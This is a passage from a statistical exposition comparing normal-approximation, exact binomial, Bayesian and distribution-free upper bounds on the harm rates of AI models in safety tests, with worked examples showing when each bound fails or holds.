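| Pr( (x̄ − μ)/(σ/√n) ≤ z ) − Φ(z) | ≤ C β/√n for every z,

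where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most z, and C is a constant that does not depend on the distribution.

Carl-Gustav Esseen showed in 1956 that C cannot be smaller than about 0.4097. *On the absolute constants in the Berry-Esseen type inequalities* (2011) lowered the proven value to 0.4748, and the current value is 0.4690. *The Berry-Esseen Constant Conjecture is Eventually True* (He and Cheng, 2026) proved that 0.4097 is correct for all distributions once n passes a threshold, but that threshold has more than 10¹⁶ digits. For two-valued scores, such as harm or no harm, an earlier result cited in that paper establishes 0.4097 at every n.

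At a harm rate of 1%, β is 9.85. With 100 cases, the theorem's limit on the error of the normal approximation is therefore about 40 percentage points. The largest actual error is 24 points, which occurs at the mean of one harm. The probability of at most one harm is 74%, but the normal approximation gives 50%. Lowering the theorem's limit to one percentage point would require about 163,000 cases.

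The theorem also assumes the true σ, so it does not account for the error from estimating σ with s. Derumigny and colleagues use it to build a guaranteed interval by adding its error term to the confidence level and controlling the error in s separately. The user must supply an upper limit K on the distribution's kurtosis, a measure of how heavy its tails are. If the error term exceeds the probability the user allows for a miss on one side, the interval is the whole number line.

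A yes-or-no score with a harm rate of 1% has a kurtosis K of 98. With an allowance of 5% on the upper side, the Berry–Esseen version of the interval is then infinite until n exceeds 85,000, even when σ is known. A harmless model could have passed under Hoeffding's bound at n = 14,979. The Berry–Esseen interval does better with moderately skewed costs, for which K is small, and its width then approaches that of the ordinary interval as n grows.

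### The leading error of the t bound

The Berry–Esseen theorem bounds the worst-case error of the normal approximation, while an Edgeworth expansion estimates the error for a particular distribution. The expansion adds correction terms to the normal curve in powers of 1/√n. The first correction depends on the skewness γ, the average of (X − μ)³ divided by σ³.

For the t statistic, Hesterberg gives the ingredients. T has a negative mean of about −γ/(2√n), because a high x̄ comes with a high s that shrinks T, while a low x̄ comes with a low s that magnifies it. T also has a skewness of about −2γ/√n, twice that of the sample average and in the opposite direction. In the expansion, the negative mean contributes 3 and the skewness contributes 2(x² − 1) to a common factor, which gives

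Pr(T ≤ x) ≈ Φ(x) + γ(2x² + 1)φ(x)/(6√n),

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve. The bound fails when T is below −z, with z = 1.645 at δ = 0.05. Substituting x = −z gives the failure rate:

Pr(U < μ) ≈ δ + γ(2z² + 1)φ(z)/(6√n).

At δ = 0.05 the second term equals 0.110 γ/√n. Exponentially distributed costs, which become steadily rarer as they grow, have a skewness of γ = 2. With 30 of them, the second term is 0.040, so the formula predicts that the upper bound fails about 9% of the time instead of 5%.

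The same calculation with the true σ gives a correction of −γ(z² − 1)φ(z)/(6√n), which is negative and about a quarter the size of the correction with s. At γ = 2 and n = 30, the failure rate would be 3.9%, slightly below the nominal rate. For positively skewed harm, the skewness of the sample average would by itself make an upper bound a little too cautious. The dependence between x̄ and s reverses the sign of the error and makes it larger.

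The t bound's failure in small samples is easy to miss if one checks normality only on sample averages. *The Practical Scope of the Central Limit Theorem* (2021) examines data with a skewness of about 5. The normal curve for the average is off by almost 5 percentage points at the centre with 50 cases, and by more than 3 with 100. That error falls to zero at one standard deviation from the centre. The error of the t statistic, however, is larger in the tail than at the centre, and a safety test depends on the tail.

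When a user asks for more confidence, the t bound's actual error rate exceeds the requested rate by a larger factor. For γ = 2 and n = 30, a user who asks for a 1% error rate gets about 2.9%, and a user who asks for 0.1% gets about 0.5%, five times the requested rate. Lowering δ from 5% to 0.1% while keeping the same margin requires 2.3 times as much data with Hoeffding's inequality, and the bound then holds with the full 99.9% confidence. The t bound requires about 3.5 times as much data, and when the data are skewed it still fails more often than the user allows.

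The total error rate of a two-sided interval hides the problem, because skew makes one end miss too often and the other too rarely. In the example with γ = 2 and n = 30, the upper end of a 90% interval misses about 9% of the time and the lower end about 1%, which add up to the nominal 10%. Hesterberg objects to judging intervals by this total because almost all statistical findings are ultimately one-sided. A safety test uses only the upper end, so its error rate is about 9% instead of the intended 5%. Published coverage figures for two-sided intervals can therefore make the t bound look safer than it is for this purpose.

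### Rare yes-or-no harms

A yes-or-no score with a small harm rate μ has a skewness of about 1/√μ. The error term therefore becomes 0.110/√(nμ), where nμ is the expected number of harmful cases in the sample. The accuracy of the bound depends almost entirely on this number. Ten thousand cases at a harm rate of 0.01% give about the same accuracy as a hundred cases at 1%, because each sample contains one harmful case on average.

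The predicted error falls to one percentage point when the expected number of harmful cases is about 120. Reaching that number takes about 12,000 tests at a harm rate of 1% and about 120,000 at 0.1%.

The expansion strictly applies only to continuous scores, and a count of harms is a whole number, so the formula needs checking against the exact answer from the binomial distribution. For each n, one finds the largest number of harms for which U is at most 1%, then computes the probability that a model with a 1% harm rate causes no more than that number.

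| Test cases | Expected harms | Most harms that still pass | Exact false-pass rate | Edgeworth prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.3 | 0 | 74.0% | 24.8% |
| 100 | 1 | 0 | 36.6% | 15.9% |
| 300 | 3 | 1 | 19.8% | 11.3% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 5 | 6.6% | 8.4% |
| 3,000 | 30 | 22 | 8.0% | 7.0% |
| 12,000 | 120 | 103 | 6.2% | 6.0% |

The formula can badly understate the danger when fewer than about ten harms are expected. At n = 100, it predicts 16%, but the true figure is 37%. From n = 1,000 on, it is within about two percentage points of the true figure at the sizes in the table, and at n = 12,000 it is almost exact.

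The exact false-pass rate falls as n grows but jumps whenever the test allows one more harm. With 1,000 cases, a model may cause at most five harms and still pass, and a model at the limit passes 6.6% of the time. With 1,003 cases, it may cause six, and the false-pass rate nearly doubles to 12.7%. A tester who studied this pattern could choose a favourable n, but the pattern depends on the limit and on δ.

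Near 12,000 cases, the false-pass rate still varies between 5.5% and 6.7%, so 120 expected harms give an error of one percentage point on average, but not at every n. To keep the rate below 6% at every larger sample size, the tester needs about 300 expected harms, or 30,000 cases at a 1% harm rate. That is about twice the 14,979 harmless cases with which Hoeffding's bound would pass a model, although Hoeffding's bound allows no harms at that size, while the t bound allows over 270 at 30,000. Still, the t bound saves the most data at the sample sizes where its coverage is worst.

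### The "n above 30" rule

Phan and colleagues report a common rule that Student's t is adequate when n > 30. The rule fails in the running example, where a model just over the limit gets through 30 cases without a harm, and so passes, 74% of the time.

Phan and colleagues' own counterexample uses continuous scores. Each score is log-normal, meaning e raised to the power of a standard normal variable, and they plot the distribution of the average of 80 such scores. It is still visibly skewed to the right, and they conclude that even sample-size thresholds much larger than 30 can be inadequate. The log-normal has a skewness of 6.2, for which the Edgeworth term predicts a failure rate of about 17% at n = 30 and 13% at n = 80. The predicted error falls to one percentage point only at about 4,600 cases. Phan and colleagues add that the importance-weighted averages used to judge new decision policies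 can also stay skewed far beyond 30 cases.

Hesterberg proposes a stricter standard. Each end of a 95% interval should miss the true value between 2.25% and 2.75% of the time, within 10% of the intended 2.5%. For exponential data, the formula requires at least 4,578 cases, and simulations suggest the number is closer to 5,000. Exponential data are only moderately skewed compared with data on rare harms.

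Hesterberg also describes how the New York regulator used t tests to check whether the telephone company Verizon met its obligation to repair faults for its competitors' customers as quickly as for its own. One data set contained 1,664 repair times, with an average of 8.4 and a standard deviation of 16.5. Even at that size, the upper end of a 95% t interval lay below the true mean about 3.5% of the time instead of 2.5%. He estimates that reducing this excess from 39% to 10% would require about 16 times as many repairs.

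For proportions, textbooks use a different rule, which requires at least five expected successes and five expected failures. Successes and failures are the right things to count, but five is too few. *Two-sided confidence interval of a binomial proportion* (2021) finds that the normal-approximation interval controls its one-sided errors only if the sample contains more than 40 successes and more than 40 failures. At a harm rate of 1%, that means about 4,000 cases.

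A rule based on n alone cannot work, because the required sample size grows with the square of the skewness. Thirty cases can be plenty for nearly symmetric scores. Skewness is hard for the tester to judge from a small sample, because it depends most on the rare large scores and the sample may contain none of them.

### Corrections for skewness

If skewness causes most of the error, one can estimate it and widen the bound. Hesterberg gives a simple version, based on a 1978 proposal by Norman Johnson:

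U = x̄ + (s/√n) · [ t + γ̂(2t² + 1)/(6√n) ],

where γ̂ is the skewness of the sample. This cancels the leading error term, so the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n. The bootstrap t achieves the same rate without an explicit formula. On exponential data, the corrected t interval meets Hesterberg's standard from about 220 cases and the bootstrap t from about 101, while the percentile bootstrap needs about 2,400 and the ordinary t interval about 5,000. For Verizon's 1,664 repair times, both corrections put the upper end about 9% farther from the average than the t interval does.

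*Beyond Normality* (2025) uses sample estimates of skewness and kurtosis to correct t tests when the sample is too small for the ordinary version. *Studentized Cheap Bootstrap* (2026) describes a bootstrap that takes less computation and has a coverage error proportional to 1/n² for symmetric two-sided intervals. That rate does not carry over to a one-sided safety test because it relies on errors on the two sides cancelling.

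All of these corrections use the same sample as the t bound. Hesterberg notes that the sample skewness is biased towards zero. A sample that misses the largest losses has an average, a standard deviation and a skewness that are all too small, so the correction is weakest in the samples where the t bound most needs correcting.

In the running example, the skewness correction raises the minimum sample size at which a model with one observed harm can pass from 266 cases to about 370. The correction has no effect on a sample without any harm, because it multiplies s, which is then zero, so the false-pass rate at n = 100 remains 37%.

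The bootstrap t bound behaves even more strangely when harms are rare. If the sample contains one harm, about 37% of the resamples leave it out. In each of these, the standard deviation is zero and T is minus infinity. The bound U uses the 5% point of T, which is then also minus infinity, so U is infinite. The same happens with two harms, which about 13% of resamples miss. If the sample contains no harms, the bound is zero, so the method accepts a hundred harmless cases as readily as the plain t bound does.

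### When the bound is too cautious

The error term has the sign of the skewness. If rare low scores stretch the distribution to the left, γ is negative and the upper bound fails less often than the user allows. With γ = −2 and n = 30, the predicted failure rate is about 1% instead of 5%. Phan and colleagues' simulations are consistent with this. In small samples, the t bound fails more than 5% of the time for a right-skewed distribution on [0, 1], but they report no such failure for its mirror image. The bound also fails too often for uniformly distributed scores, which have no skewness, so other errors also matter at very small n.

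Negative skewness arises when a test compares a new model with the one in use. Suppose each score is the harm from the new model minus the harm from the old one, and the user requires the average difference to be at most zero. If the old model occasionally causes harm that the new one avoids, most scores are 0 and a few are −1.

With the t bound, evidence of improvement can make the new model fail. If 20 cases all end in a tie, x̄ and s are zero, so U is zero and the new model passes. If instead the new model avoids one harm that the old model causes, x̄ falls to −0.05, but s/√n rises from 0 to 0.05. The multiplier at 20 cases is 1.73, so U is −0.05 + 0.086, or about 0.036, and the new model fails. It also fails with two avoided harms, but passes with three because x̄ has then fallen by more than the margin has grown.

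## Exact bounds when the outcome is yes or no

The t bound fails on rare harms because the number of harmful cases in a sample is far from normally distributed. When every test case is either harmful or harmless, the true distribution of that number is known. If a model causes harm at rate μ and the n cases are independent, the probability of exactly k harms is

Pr(K = k) = C(n, k) · μᵏ · (1 − μ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

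where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases out of n. This is the binomial distribution. Its only unknown is μ, so a tester can calculate the probability of an error directly instead of approximating it.

In 1934, C. J. Clopper and Egon Pearson used this fact to build a confidence bound. Statisticians call the bound exact, and *Exact, narrow and fast* (2026) explains that this means its coverage is guaranteed. The actual coverage is usually somewhat above 95%.

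### Inverting the binomial test

Suppose the tester has seen k harms in n cases. For each possible harm rate p, the tester asks how likely a model with that rate would be to cause k harms or fewer. If the answer is less than δ, the tester rules p out. The probability of so few harms falls steadily as p rises, so the tester rules out every rate above some cut-off and keeps every rate below it. The cut-off is the upper bound U, and it solves

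Pr( at most k harms in n cases, at harm rate U ) = δ.

If every case is harmful, U is 1.

The bound fails if it lies below the true rate μ, which happens only when the tester has wrongly ruled μ out. The tester rules μ out when the sample contains so few harms that a model with rate μ would cause that many or fewer with probability below δ. Let k* be the largest number of harms for which this is true. The bound then fails exactly when the sample contains k* harms or fewer, which has probability below δ by the definition of k*. If no such number exists, the bound cannot fail.

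Statistical software computes U from a beta distribution, which covers the range from 0 to 1 and has two parameters. Here the parameters are k + 1 and n − k, and U is the point that a variable with this distribution exceeds with probability δ. The general bound of Phan and colleagues, which works for any scores with a known maximum, reduces to Clopper–Pearson when the scores can only be 0 or 1.

### No harm in n cases

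With no harms, the equation for U becomes (1 − U)ⁿ = δ, so

U = 1 − δ^(1/n).

For large n this is close to ln(1/δ)/n. At δ = 0.05 the logarithm is 2.996, which gives the "rule of three", an upper bound of about 3/n on the harm rate after n harmless cases. Kaur (2026) credits the rule to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and applies it to sets of adversarial prompts for language models in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. A model that gives no harmful output on the 520 prompts of the AdvBench benchmark has a harm rate of at most 0.57% on prompts of that kind, with 95% confidence.

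In the running example, the model passes after 299 harmless cases, the smallest n for which 0.99ⁿ is at most 0.05. Hoeffding's bound requires 14,979, about fifty times as many. For a model with harm rate L, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of a harm-free sample to e^(−2nL²), but the actual probability is (1 − L)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−nL). The exponents differ by a factor of 1/(2L), which is 50 when L is 1%.

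Every guaranteed bound needs at least 299 cases, because a model whose harm rate is just over the limit still has a slightly more than 5% chance of causing no harm in 298. The table below gives the smallest number of harmless cases needed at other limits and confidence levels.

| Limit on the harm rate | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.01 | δ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 | 66 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 | 688 |
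| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 | 6,905 |

With the exact bound, making the limit ten times lower takes ten times the data, whereas with Hoeffding's bound it takes a hundred times. A hospital that tolerates a 0.1% rate of missed tumours would need to test the model on 2,995 malignant tumours, all classified correctly, instead of 1.5 million. That is still a large collection, but a big hospital or a group of hospitals might have it.

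Testers who use standard software should check which bound it returns. Many functions give a two-sided 95% interval, which allows a 2.5% error at each end. After n harmless cases, the upper end of that interval is 1 − 0.025^(1/n), the formula in *Scoring What Matters* (2026), or about 3.7/n. A tester who compares this number with the limit is in effect asking for 97.5% confidence and needs 368 harmless cases instead of 299. The upper end of a two-sided 90% interval gives the one-sided 95% bound.

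### One or two harmful cases

With a sample of 299 cases, a single harm is enough to fail the check, so a model that meets the user's limit can still fail by chance. A model with a true harm rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the rate the user allows, gets through 299 cases without a harm only 74% of the time. At a true rate of 0.5%, it does so 22% of the time.

If one of the 299 cases is harmful, the bound rises from just under 1% to 1.58%, and with two it is 2.09%. For larger samples, the bound is about 4.7/n after one harm and 6.3/n after two. The model can therefore pass with one harm if the sample has at least 473 cases, and with two if it has at least 628. The extra cases make a good model much more likely to pass. The model with a harm rate of 0.1% passes the 628-case test 97% of the time, while a model at the 1% limit still passes less than 5% of the time.

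The tester has to choose the sample size before looking at the results. Suppose a tester runs 299 cases, finds one harm, and then continues to 473 in the hope of finding no more. Each test is valid alone, but a model at the limit passes at least one of them 7.6% of the time.

When the observed harm rate is higher, the reduction in the number of cases needed compared with Hoeffding's bound is similar. A model that causes six harms in 1,200 cases (0.5%) passes the Clopper–Pearson test, while Hoeffding's bound needs 59,915 cases at the same rate.

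Kaur works through a published result. In Anthropic's report on Claude 2, the model's response was judged worse than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. The exact two-sided 95% interval for the rate per prompt runs from 0.33% to 3.09%. Four such responses would be compatible with a 1% limit only in a sample of at least 913 prompts.

Because the number of harms is a whole number, the false-pass rate can rarely equal δ. With 1,000 cases, the Clopper–Pearson test allows four harms, and a model at the limit passes 2.9% of the time. Allowing five harms, as the t bound does, would raise this to 6.6%. No rule based on the number of harms gives exactly 5% at this sample size, so a tester who needs the guarantee must accept 2.9%. How far the rate falls below 5% depends on the sample size. With 472 cases, the test allows no harms and a model at the limit passes only 0.9% of the time. With 473,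 the test allows one harm and the rate rises to almost 5%. Sizes such as 299, 473 and 628, the smallest at which the test allows zero, one and two harms, make the best use of the data.

### The Wilson and Bayesian alternatives

Many statisticians consider the Clopper–Pearson interval too wide and recommend alternatives whose coverage is close to 95% but sometimes below it. The two most common in the evaluation of language models are the Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior.

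Edwin Wilson's interval, from 1927, uses the normal approximation but avoids estimating the spread from the sample. For each candidate rate p, the tester calculates the standard deviation that the sample average would have if p were the true rate, √(p(1 − p)/n), and rules p out if the observed rate lies more than z of these standard deviations below it. Solving for the largest rate that survives gives

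U = [ x̄ + z²/(2n) + z √( x̄(1 − x̄)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / (1 + z²/n),

with z = 1.645 at δ = 0.05. After n harmless cases this is z²/(n + z²), or about 2.7/n, so the margin does not collapse to zero as it does with the t bound. The bound is still only approximate.

The Bayesian method starts from a prior, a distribution describing the tester's beliefs about the harm rate before seeing any data. A uniform prior treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After k harms in n cases, Bayes' theorem turns this uniform prior into a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k + 1, so the method is also called Beta–Bernoulli. The upper bound is the 95th percentile of this beta distribution.

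Unlike a confidence bound, this supports the statement that, given the data, the model's harm rate is below U with 95% probability. That statement is only as reliable as the prior. If harm rates vary from model to model according to the prior, the bound also covers the true rate 95% of the time on average over models, at every sample size. For any one rate, coverage may be higher or lower.

### Bowyer and colleagues' simulations

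Bowyer and colleagues compared these methods on simulated evaluations of language models, in which each answer is either correct or incorrect. They drew 100 true accuracies from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. For each accuracy, they generated 200 data sets at each of four sizes: 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They computed intervals at 100 confidence levels from 80% to 99.5% and counted how often the intervals contained the true accuracy. This coverage rate varied by only about a tenth of a percentage point across five random seeds.

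The normal and bootstrap intervals covered the truth too rarely. At 100 questions, the nominal 95% normal interval covered it only 92.5% of the time, and the shortfall was larger in smaller data sets. For any coverage these intervals did achieve, another method achieved it with a narrower interval. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to their nominal levels at all four data-set sizes. Clopper–Pearson covered the truth more often than its nominal level required, and the authors regard it as too conservative in practice.

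A further experiment used clustered questions, such as several questions about one passage of text. A model that misunderstands the passage is likely to get several of them wrong, so the answers are not independent. The simulation drew each cluster's accuracy at random around the model's overall accuracy. The normal interval failed on small samples even with a standard correction for clustering, and the Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals, which assume independent cases, failed too. Only a Bayesian method that modelled the clusters reached its nominal coverage across sample sizes. It had an advantage because the simulation generated the data from the same cluster model that the method assumed.

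In the paired setting, two models answer the same questions and the goal is to estimate the difference between their accuracies. Bowyer and colleagues simulated correlated answers, mostly with positive correlation, because a question that is hard for one model tends to be hard for the other. All the non-Bayesian methods they tried had coverage well below the nominal level in small samples. They recommend a Bayesian method that accounts for the correlation, because it had much better coverage and can give narrower intervals than a method that treats the two sets of answers as independent.

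For a single model and independent questions, they recommend the Wilson or the Bayesian interval. Both take a line or two of code.

They do not dispute that the normal approximation is usually good enough when its assumptions hold, but they argue that the alternatives are just as easy to use, no worse in large samples and much better in small ones. They avoid naming a threshold below which the normal approximation is always wrong, because whether a sample is "large enough" depends on the context and is hard to know in advance. Their slowest method took 200 milliseconds, so computing time is not an obstacle.

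They answer the objection that Bayesian results depend on the prior by arguing that a uniform prior lets the data determine the interval. They also tested this prior on accuracies drawn from other distributions. The Bayesian intervals were then sometimes too wide in small samples, but their coverage was generally at least as high as that of the normal intervals.

### Average coverage and rare harms

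Unlike these simulations, a safety test uses only the upper end of the interval, and that end must hold for models just over the limit, which in the running example means harm rates just above 1%. When accuracies are spread evenly from 0 to 1, only about one model in a hundred has an error rate below 1%, and about one more has a rate between 1% and 2%. Average coverage is therefore almost no evidence of coverage near the limit. With 100 cases, the normal interval covers the true rate 92.5% of the time on average, but only about 63% of the time at a harm rate of 1%.

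The uniform distribution also favours the Bayesian interval. Bowyer and colleagues drew the accuracies from the same distribution that the method uses as its prior, which guarantees that its average coverage equals the nominal level. Their additional tests at fixed accuracies are more informative, but the highest accuracy was 95%, and the corresponding 5% error rate is still higher than the rate of a rare harm.

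Garthwaite, Moustafa and Elfadaly (2021) examine the difference between average and worst-case coverage in *Locally correct confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*. They plot the coverage of one-sided bounds against the true rate and get a sawtooth that drops suddenly wherever the rate passes a value the bound can take. Of the seven methods they compare, only Clopper–Pearson keeps the lowest points of the sawtooth at or above the nominal level. They also note that the Wilson interval's one-sided errors partly cancel in its two-sided coverage.

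The lowest points are easy to calculate for the safety test. For each method, the table gives the smallest sample with no harmful outcomes that passes, and how often a model at the 1% limit produces such a sample.

| Method, with δ = 0.05 | Harmless cases needed | False-pass rate at that size |
|---|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson | 299 | 4.95% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 298 | 5.004% |
| Wilson | 268 | 6.8% |
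| Mid-p | 230 | 9.9% |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | 191 | 14.7% |
| Student's t | 2 | 98.0% |

The Wilson bound does not hold, because it passes a model at the limit 6.8% of the time when the user has asked for at most 5%. The excess shrinks with more data. The rate is about 6.2% at the sample size where the test first allows one harm, and about 6.0% where it first allows two. But a lower limit brings the excess back at a larger n. If the limit is 0.1%, the Wilson test first passes a model after 2,703 harmless cases, and the false-pass rate there is 6.7%. This failure is mild compared with the t bound's, and a user who would accept a rate of 7% could use the Wilson bound.

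The result also depends on δ. At δ = 0.025 the Wilson bound after a harmless sample is slightly higher than Clopper–Pearson's, so it is valid for that sample. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a benchmark of advice from language models, reports 5.6% as the upper end of a two-sided 95% Wilson interval for a failure that did not occur in 65 cases. The exact two-sided interval ends at 5.5%. At δ = 0.1, however, a model at the limit can pass the Wilson test about 19% of the time. A tester would have to check whether the Wilson bound is valid for each combination of n, δ and limit, and anyone who can do that calculation can compute the exact bound instead.

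The Bayesian bound with a uniform prior almost guarantees a false-pass rate of at most δ. For k harms in n cases, it equals the Clopper–Pearson bound for k harms in n + 1 cases, as if the tester had seen one more harmless case. A model that passes the Bayesian test with n cases and then produces a harmless case would therefore also pass the exact test with n + 1 cases. If the model's harm rate is at the limit L, the extra case is harmless with probability 1 − L, and the chance of passing the exact test is at most δ. The Bayesian test's false-pass rate is therefore at most δ/(1 − L), which is 5.05% when δ is 5% and the limit is 1%.

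The uniform-prior bound holds so well because, before any testing, the prior gives the model only a 1% chance of meeting the limit. The Jeffreys prior, another common default, puts more weight on rates near 0 and near 1. This raises that chance to 6.4% and lets a model at the limit pass 14.7% of the time. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) describes the one-sided Jeffreys bound as having favourable frequentist properties, which is fair across the whole range of rates but not at this limit. An informative prior, chosen because earlier models had been safe, could let a model at the limit pass even more often.

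Garthwaite and colleagues propose a compromise between guaranteed and approximate coverage, requiring the average coverage between each drop in the sawtooth and the next to be at least 95%. The mid-p method, which counts only half the probability of the observed number of harms, meets this requirement at the usual confidence levels. In a safety test, however, the user fixes the limit, and a candidate model may have a harm rate just above it. If coverage is low at that rate, good coverage at slightly higher rates does not compensate. *Two-sided confidence interval of a binomial proportion* also averages errors over a range of rates, but still finds that the mid-p interval's error at one end can reach 3.8% instead of 2.5% when the range is narrow.

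### Follow-ups

Studies from 2026 agree with Bowyer and colleagues about the normal and bootstrap intervals but disagree on what should replace them. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated evaluations with 15 to 100 cases and reported each method's worst coverage as well as its average, since an average can hide poor coverage in some settings. The true pass rates ranged from 2% to 98%, reaching closer to the rare-harm region than most of Bowyer and colleagues' checks. Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval for a single yes-or-no rate, but evaluates it as a two-sided 95% interval, whose upper end corresponds to δ = 0.025.

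For paired comparisons, Arawjo disagrees with the earlier recommendation, finding that the Bayesian method of Bowyer and colleagues deteriorates beyond about 125 cases and that a simple formula by Douglas Bonett and Robert Price has better worst-case coverage and runs much faster. The formula adds one imaginary case in which only the first model fails and one in which only the second does, then applies the normal approximation. When a new and an old model tie on all of 20 cases, the t bound on the difference in harm is zero, but the Bonett–Price bound is about 0.11, so the new model does not pass. The formula avoids the t bound's worst failure but provides no guarantee.

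*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) simulated text classifiers with true performance between 50% and 95% on samples of 10 to 250 texts. Coverage of the 95% Wilson interval fell to 89% at worst. Clopper–Pearson coverage stayed above 95% in almost every case, with intervals that were only modestly wider.

Critics of Clopper–Pearson object to that extra width, which is reasonable when the aim is to describe a model's accuracy. For 50 cases and a nominal level of 95%, Garthwaite and colleagues report average one-sided coverage of 96.6% for Clopper–Pearson and 94.9% for Wilson, which is closer to the target. They add that the exact method's excess caution becomes negligible in large samples. In the running example, the Wilson bound would reduce the 299 required test cases by 31, and the uniform prior would reduce them by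 one. A safety test that scores each case as harmful or harmless would lose its guarantee under either method, in return for only a small reduction in testing.

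## Guaranteed bounds tighter than Hoeffding's

The exact bound applies only when every score is 0 or 1. Many harms vary in severity, and scoring them as yes or no can erase the difference between a mild episode of low blood sugar and a coma. For graded scores, testers can use several bounds other than Hoeffding's or Student's t. These bounds hold at every sample size for all distributions on a known range, and they are tighter than Hoeffding's because they use more information from the sample than its average.

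In one skewed sample, a tester scores 100 cases on a scale from 0 (no harm) to 1 (the worst possible harm). Ninety-seven cases score 0 and the other three score 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, so the average is 0.01 and the standard deviation s is 0.061. At δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's guaranteed upper bound on the true average is 0.132, while Student's bound, which is not guaranteed, is 0.020.

### Adding the sample variance

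If the tester knew the true variance σ², instead of assuming the largest possible one as Hoeffding's bound does, an inequality that George Bennett published in 1962 would give a better bound. For scores between 0 and 1, the true mean is at most

(sample average) + √(2σ² ln(1/δ)/n) + ln(1/δ)/(3n)

with probability at least 1 − δ. The tester does not know σ², however, and putting the sample variance in its place would repeat the mistake of the t bound. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, solve this by also bounding the error in the sample standard deviation. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

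σ ≤ s + √(2 ln(1/δ)/(n − 1)).

After 100 harmless cases s is zero, but at 97.5% confidence this inequality still allows σ to be as large as 0.27. Maurer and Pontil give each of the two inequalities half of the permitted error, δ/2, so the probability that either fails is at most δ. Combining them gives the empirical Bernstein bound, here for scores between a and b:

U = (sample average) + √(2s² ln(2/δ)/n) + 7(b − a) ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)).

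The second term resembles the margin of the t bound, with a multiplier of 2.72 at δ = 0.05 instead of about 1.65. The third term does not depend on the scores, so a sample with no spread still gets a margin. Six-sevenths of this term accounts for the uncertainty about σ, and the rest comes from Bennett's inequality. The term divides the range by n, whereas Hoeffding's margin divides it by √n.

In the running example, if no test case in the sample causes harm, only the third term remains, which is 8.61/(n − 1). It falls to 1% at n = 862, compared with n = 14,979 for Hoeffding's bound. A model that causes harm in 0.5% of test cases passes with about 4,200 cases, compared with 59,915 under Hoeffding's bound.

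The bound is tighter than Hoeffding's only when there are enough cases and the spread of the scores, s, is small enough. With no spread at all, it becomes tighter at 52 cases. With s = 0.1, which is typical of yes-or-no scores at a 1% harm rate, it becomes tighter at 84 cases, with s = 0.3 at about 445, and with s = 0.4 at about 3,900. If s is above 0.45, it is never tighter, because its larger multiplier outweighs the benefit of using the variance.

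For the graded sample, the three terms are 0.010, 0.017 and 0.087, so U is 0.114. The third term makes up most of the margin, and the bound is only slightly tighter than Hoeffding's at this sample size. Even in very large samples, where the third term is negligible, the bound needs about 2.7 times as many cases as a normal approximation for the same margin because of its multiplier of 2.72.

### Anderson's band

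In 1969, T. W. Anderson proposed bounding the whole distribution of scores and then finding the largest mean it could have within those bounds. The distribution function F(x) is the share of all cases that score x or less. The empirical distribution function is the same share computed from the sample, and it steps up by 1/n at each sample score.

The staircase can lie above F, which makes the model look safer than it is. The probability that it exceeds F by more than a given amount somewhere on the scale is the same for every continuous distribution and no larger for any other. The tester can therefore find a constant β, depending only on n and δ, such that the staircase lowered by β stays at or below F everywhere with probability at least 1 − δ. For 100 cases and δ = 0.05, β is 0.121.

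A lower distribution function means that more cases have high scores, so the lowered staircase has the largest mean of any distribution inside the band. To compute that mean, the tester changes the lowest-scoring 12.1% of the sample to b and takes the average again. In the graded sample these are all harmless cases, and changing their scores from 0 to 1 raises the average from 0.010 to 0.131.

Phan and colleagues cite a proof that, when δ is at most 0.5, Anderson's bound is never looser than Hoeffding's and is strictly tighter with three or more cases. It also requires knowing only the upper end of the score range. The improvement depends on where the scores lie. If all 100 cases scored 0.5, Anderson's bound would be 0.560 and Hoeffding's 0.622, because Anderson's worst case moves scores only half the length of the scale. When harm is rare, most scores are at the bottom of the scale, so there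 is almost no improvement. In the running example, Anderson's bound requires about 14,950 harmless cases, about 30 fewer than Hoeffding's.

The band wastes data because it has the same width everywhere. That width is necessary in the middle of the distribution, where the staircase varies most, but rare harms are at the top, where a narrower band would suffice. If 12% of all cases were harmful, a sample of 100 would include no harmful cases only about three times in a million, yet the 95% band still allows for a 12% harm rate when the sample includes none.

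### Ranking the samples

The bound of Phan and colleagues also starts from the distribution function but does not use a band of fixed width. Suppose that the tester knew the true share of cases at or below each score in the sample. Write x₁ ≤ … ≤ xₙ for the ordered scores and u₁ ≤ … ≤ uₙ for these shares. A share u₂ − u₁ of all cases then lies between the two lowest scores, and at worst all of them score x₂. A share 1 − uₙ lies above the highest score in the sample, and at worst all of those cases score b. The true mean is therefore at most

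m(x, u) = x₁u₁ + x₂(u₂ − u₁) + … + xₙ(uₙ − uₙ₋₁) + b(1 − uₙ).

The tester does not know the shares but knows how they vary from sample to sample. For continuous scores, they are distributed like n random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and sorted. The tester can therefore simulate many sets of shares to see how large m might be.

Phan and colleagues add a step that lets them prove coverage. The tester first chooses a rule T that ranks all possible samples from least to most harmful. For each draw of u, the tester finds the largest m among all samples ranked no higher than the observed one. The upper bound U is the 95th percentile of these maximums.

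The proof considers an observed sample x for which U is below the true mean μ. Then the maximum reaches μ in at most 5% of the draws. If a fresh sample from the same model ranks no higher than x, its m, computed with its own true shares, is at least μ, so the maximum is too. A fresh sample therefore ranks no higher than x with probability at most 5%, so x is in the lowest 5% of the ranking. The tester observes such a sample with probability at most 5%.

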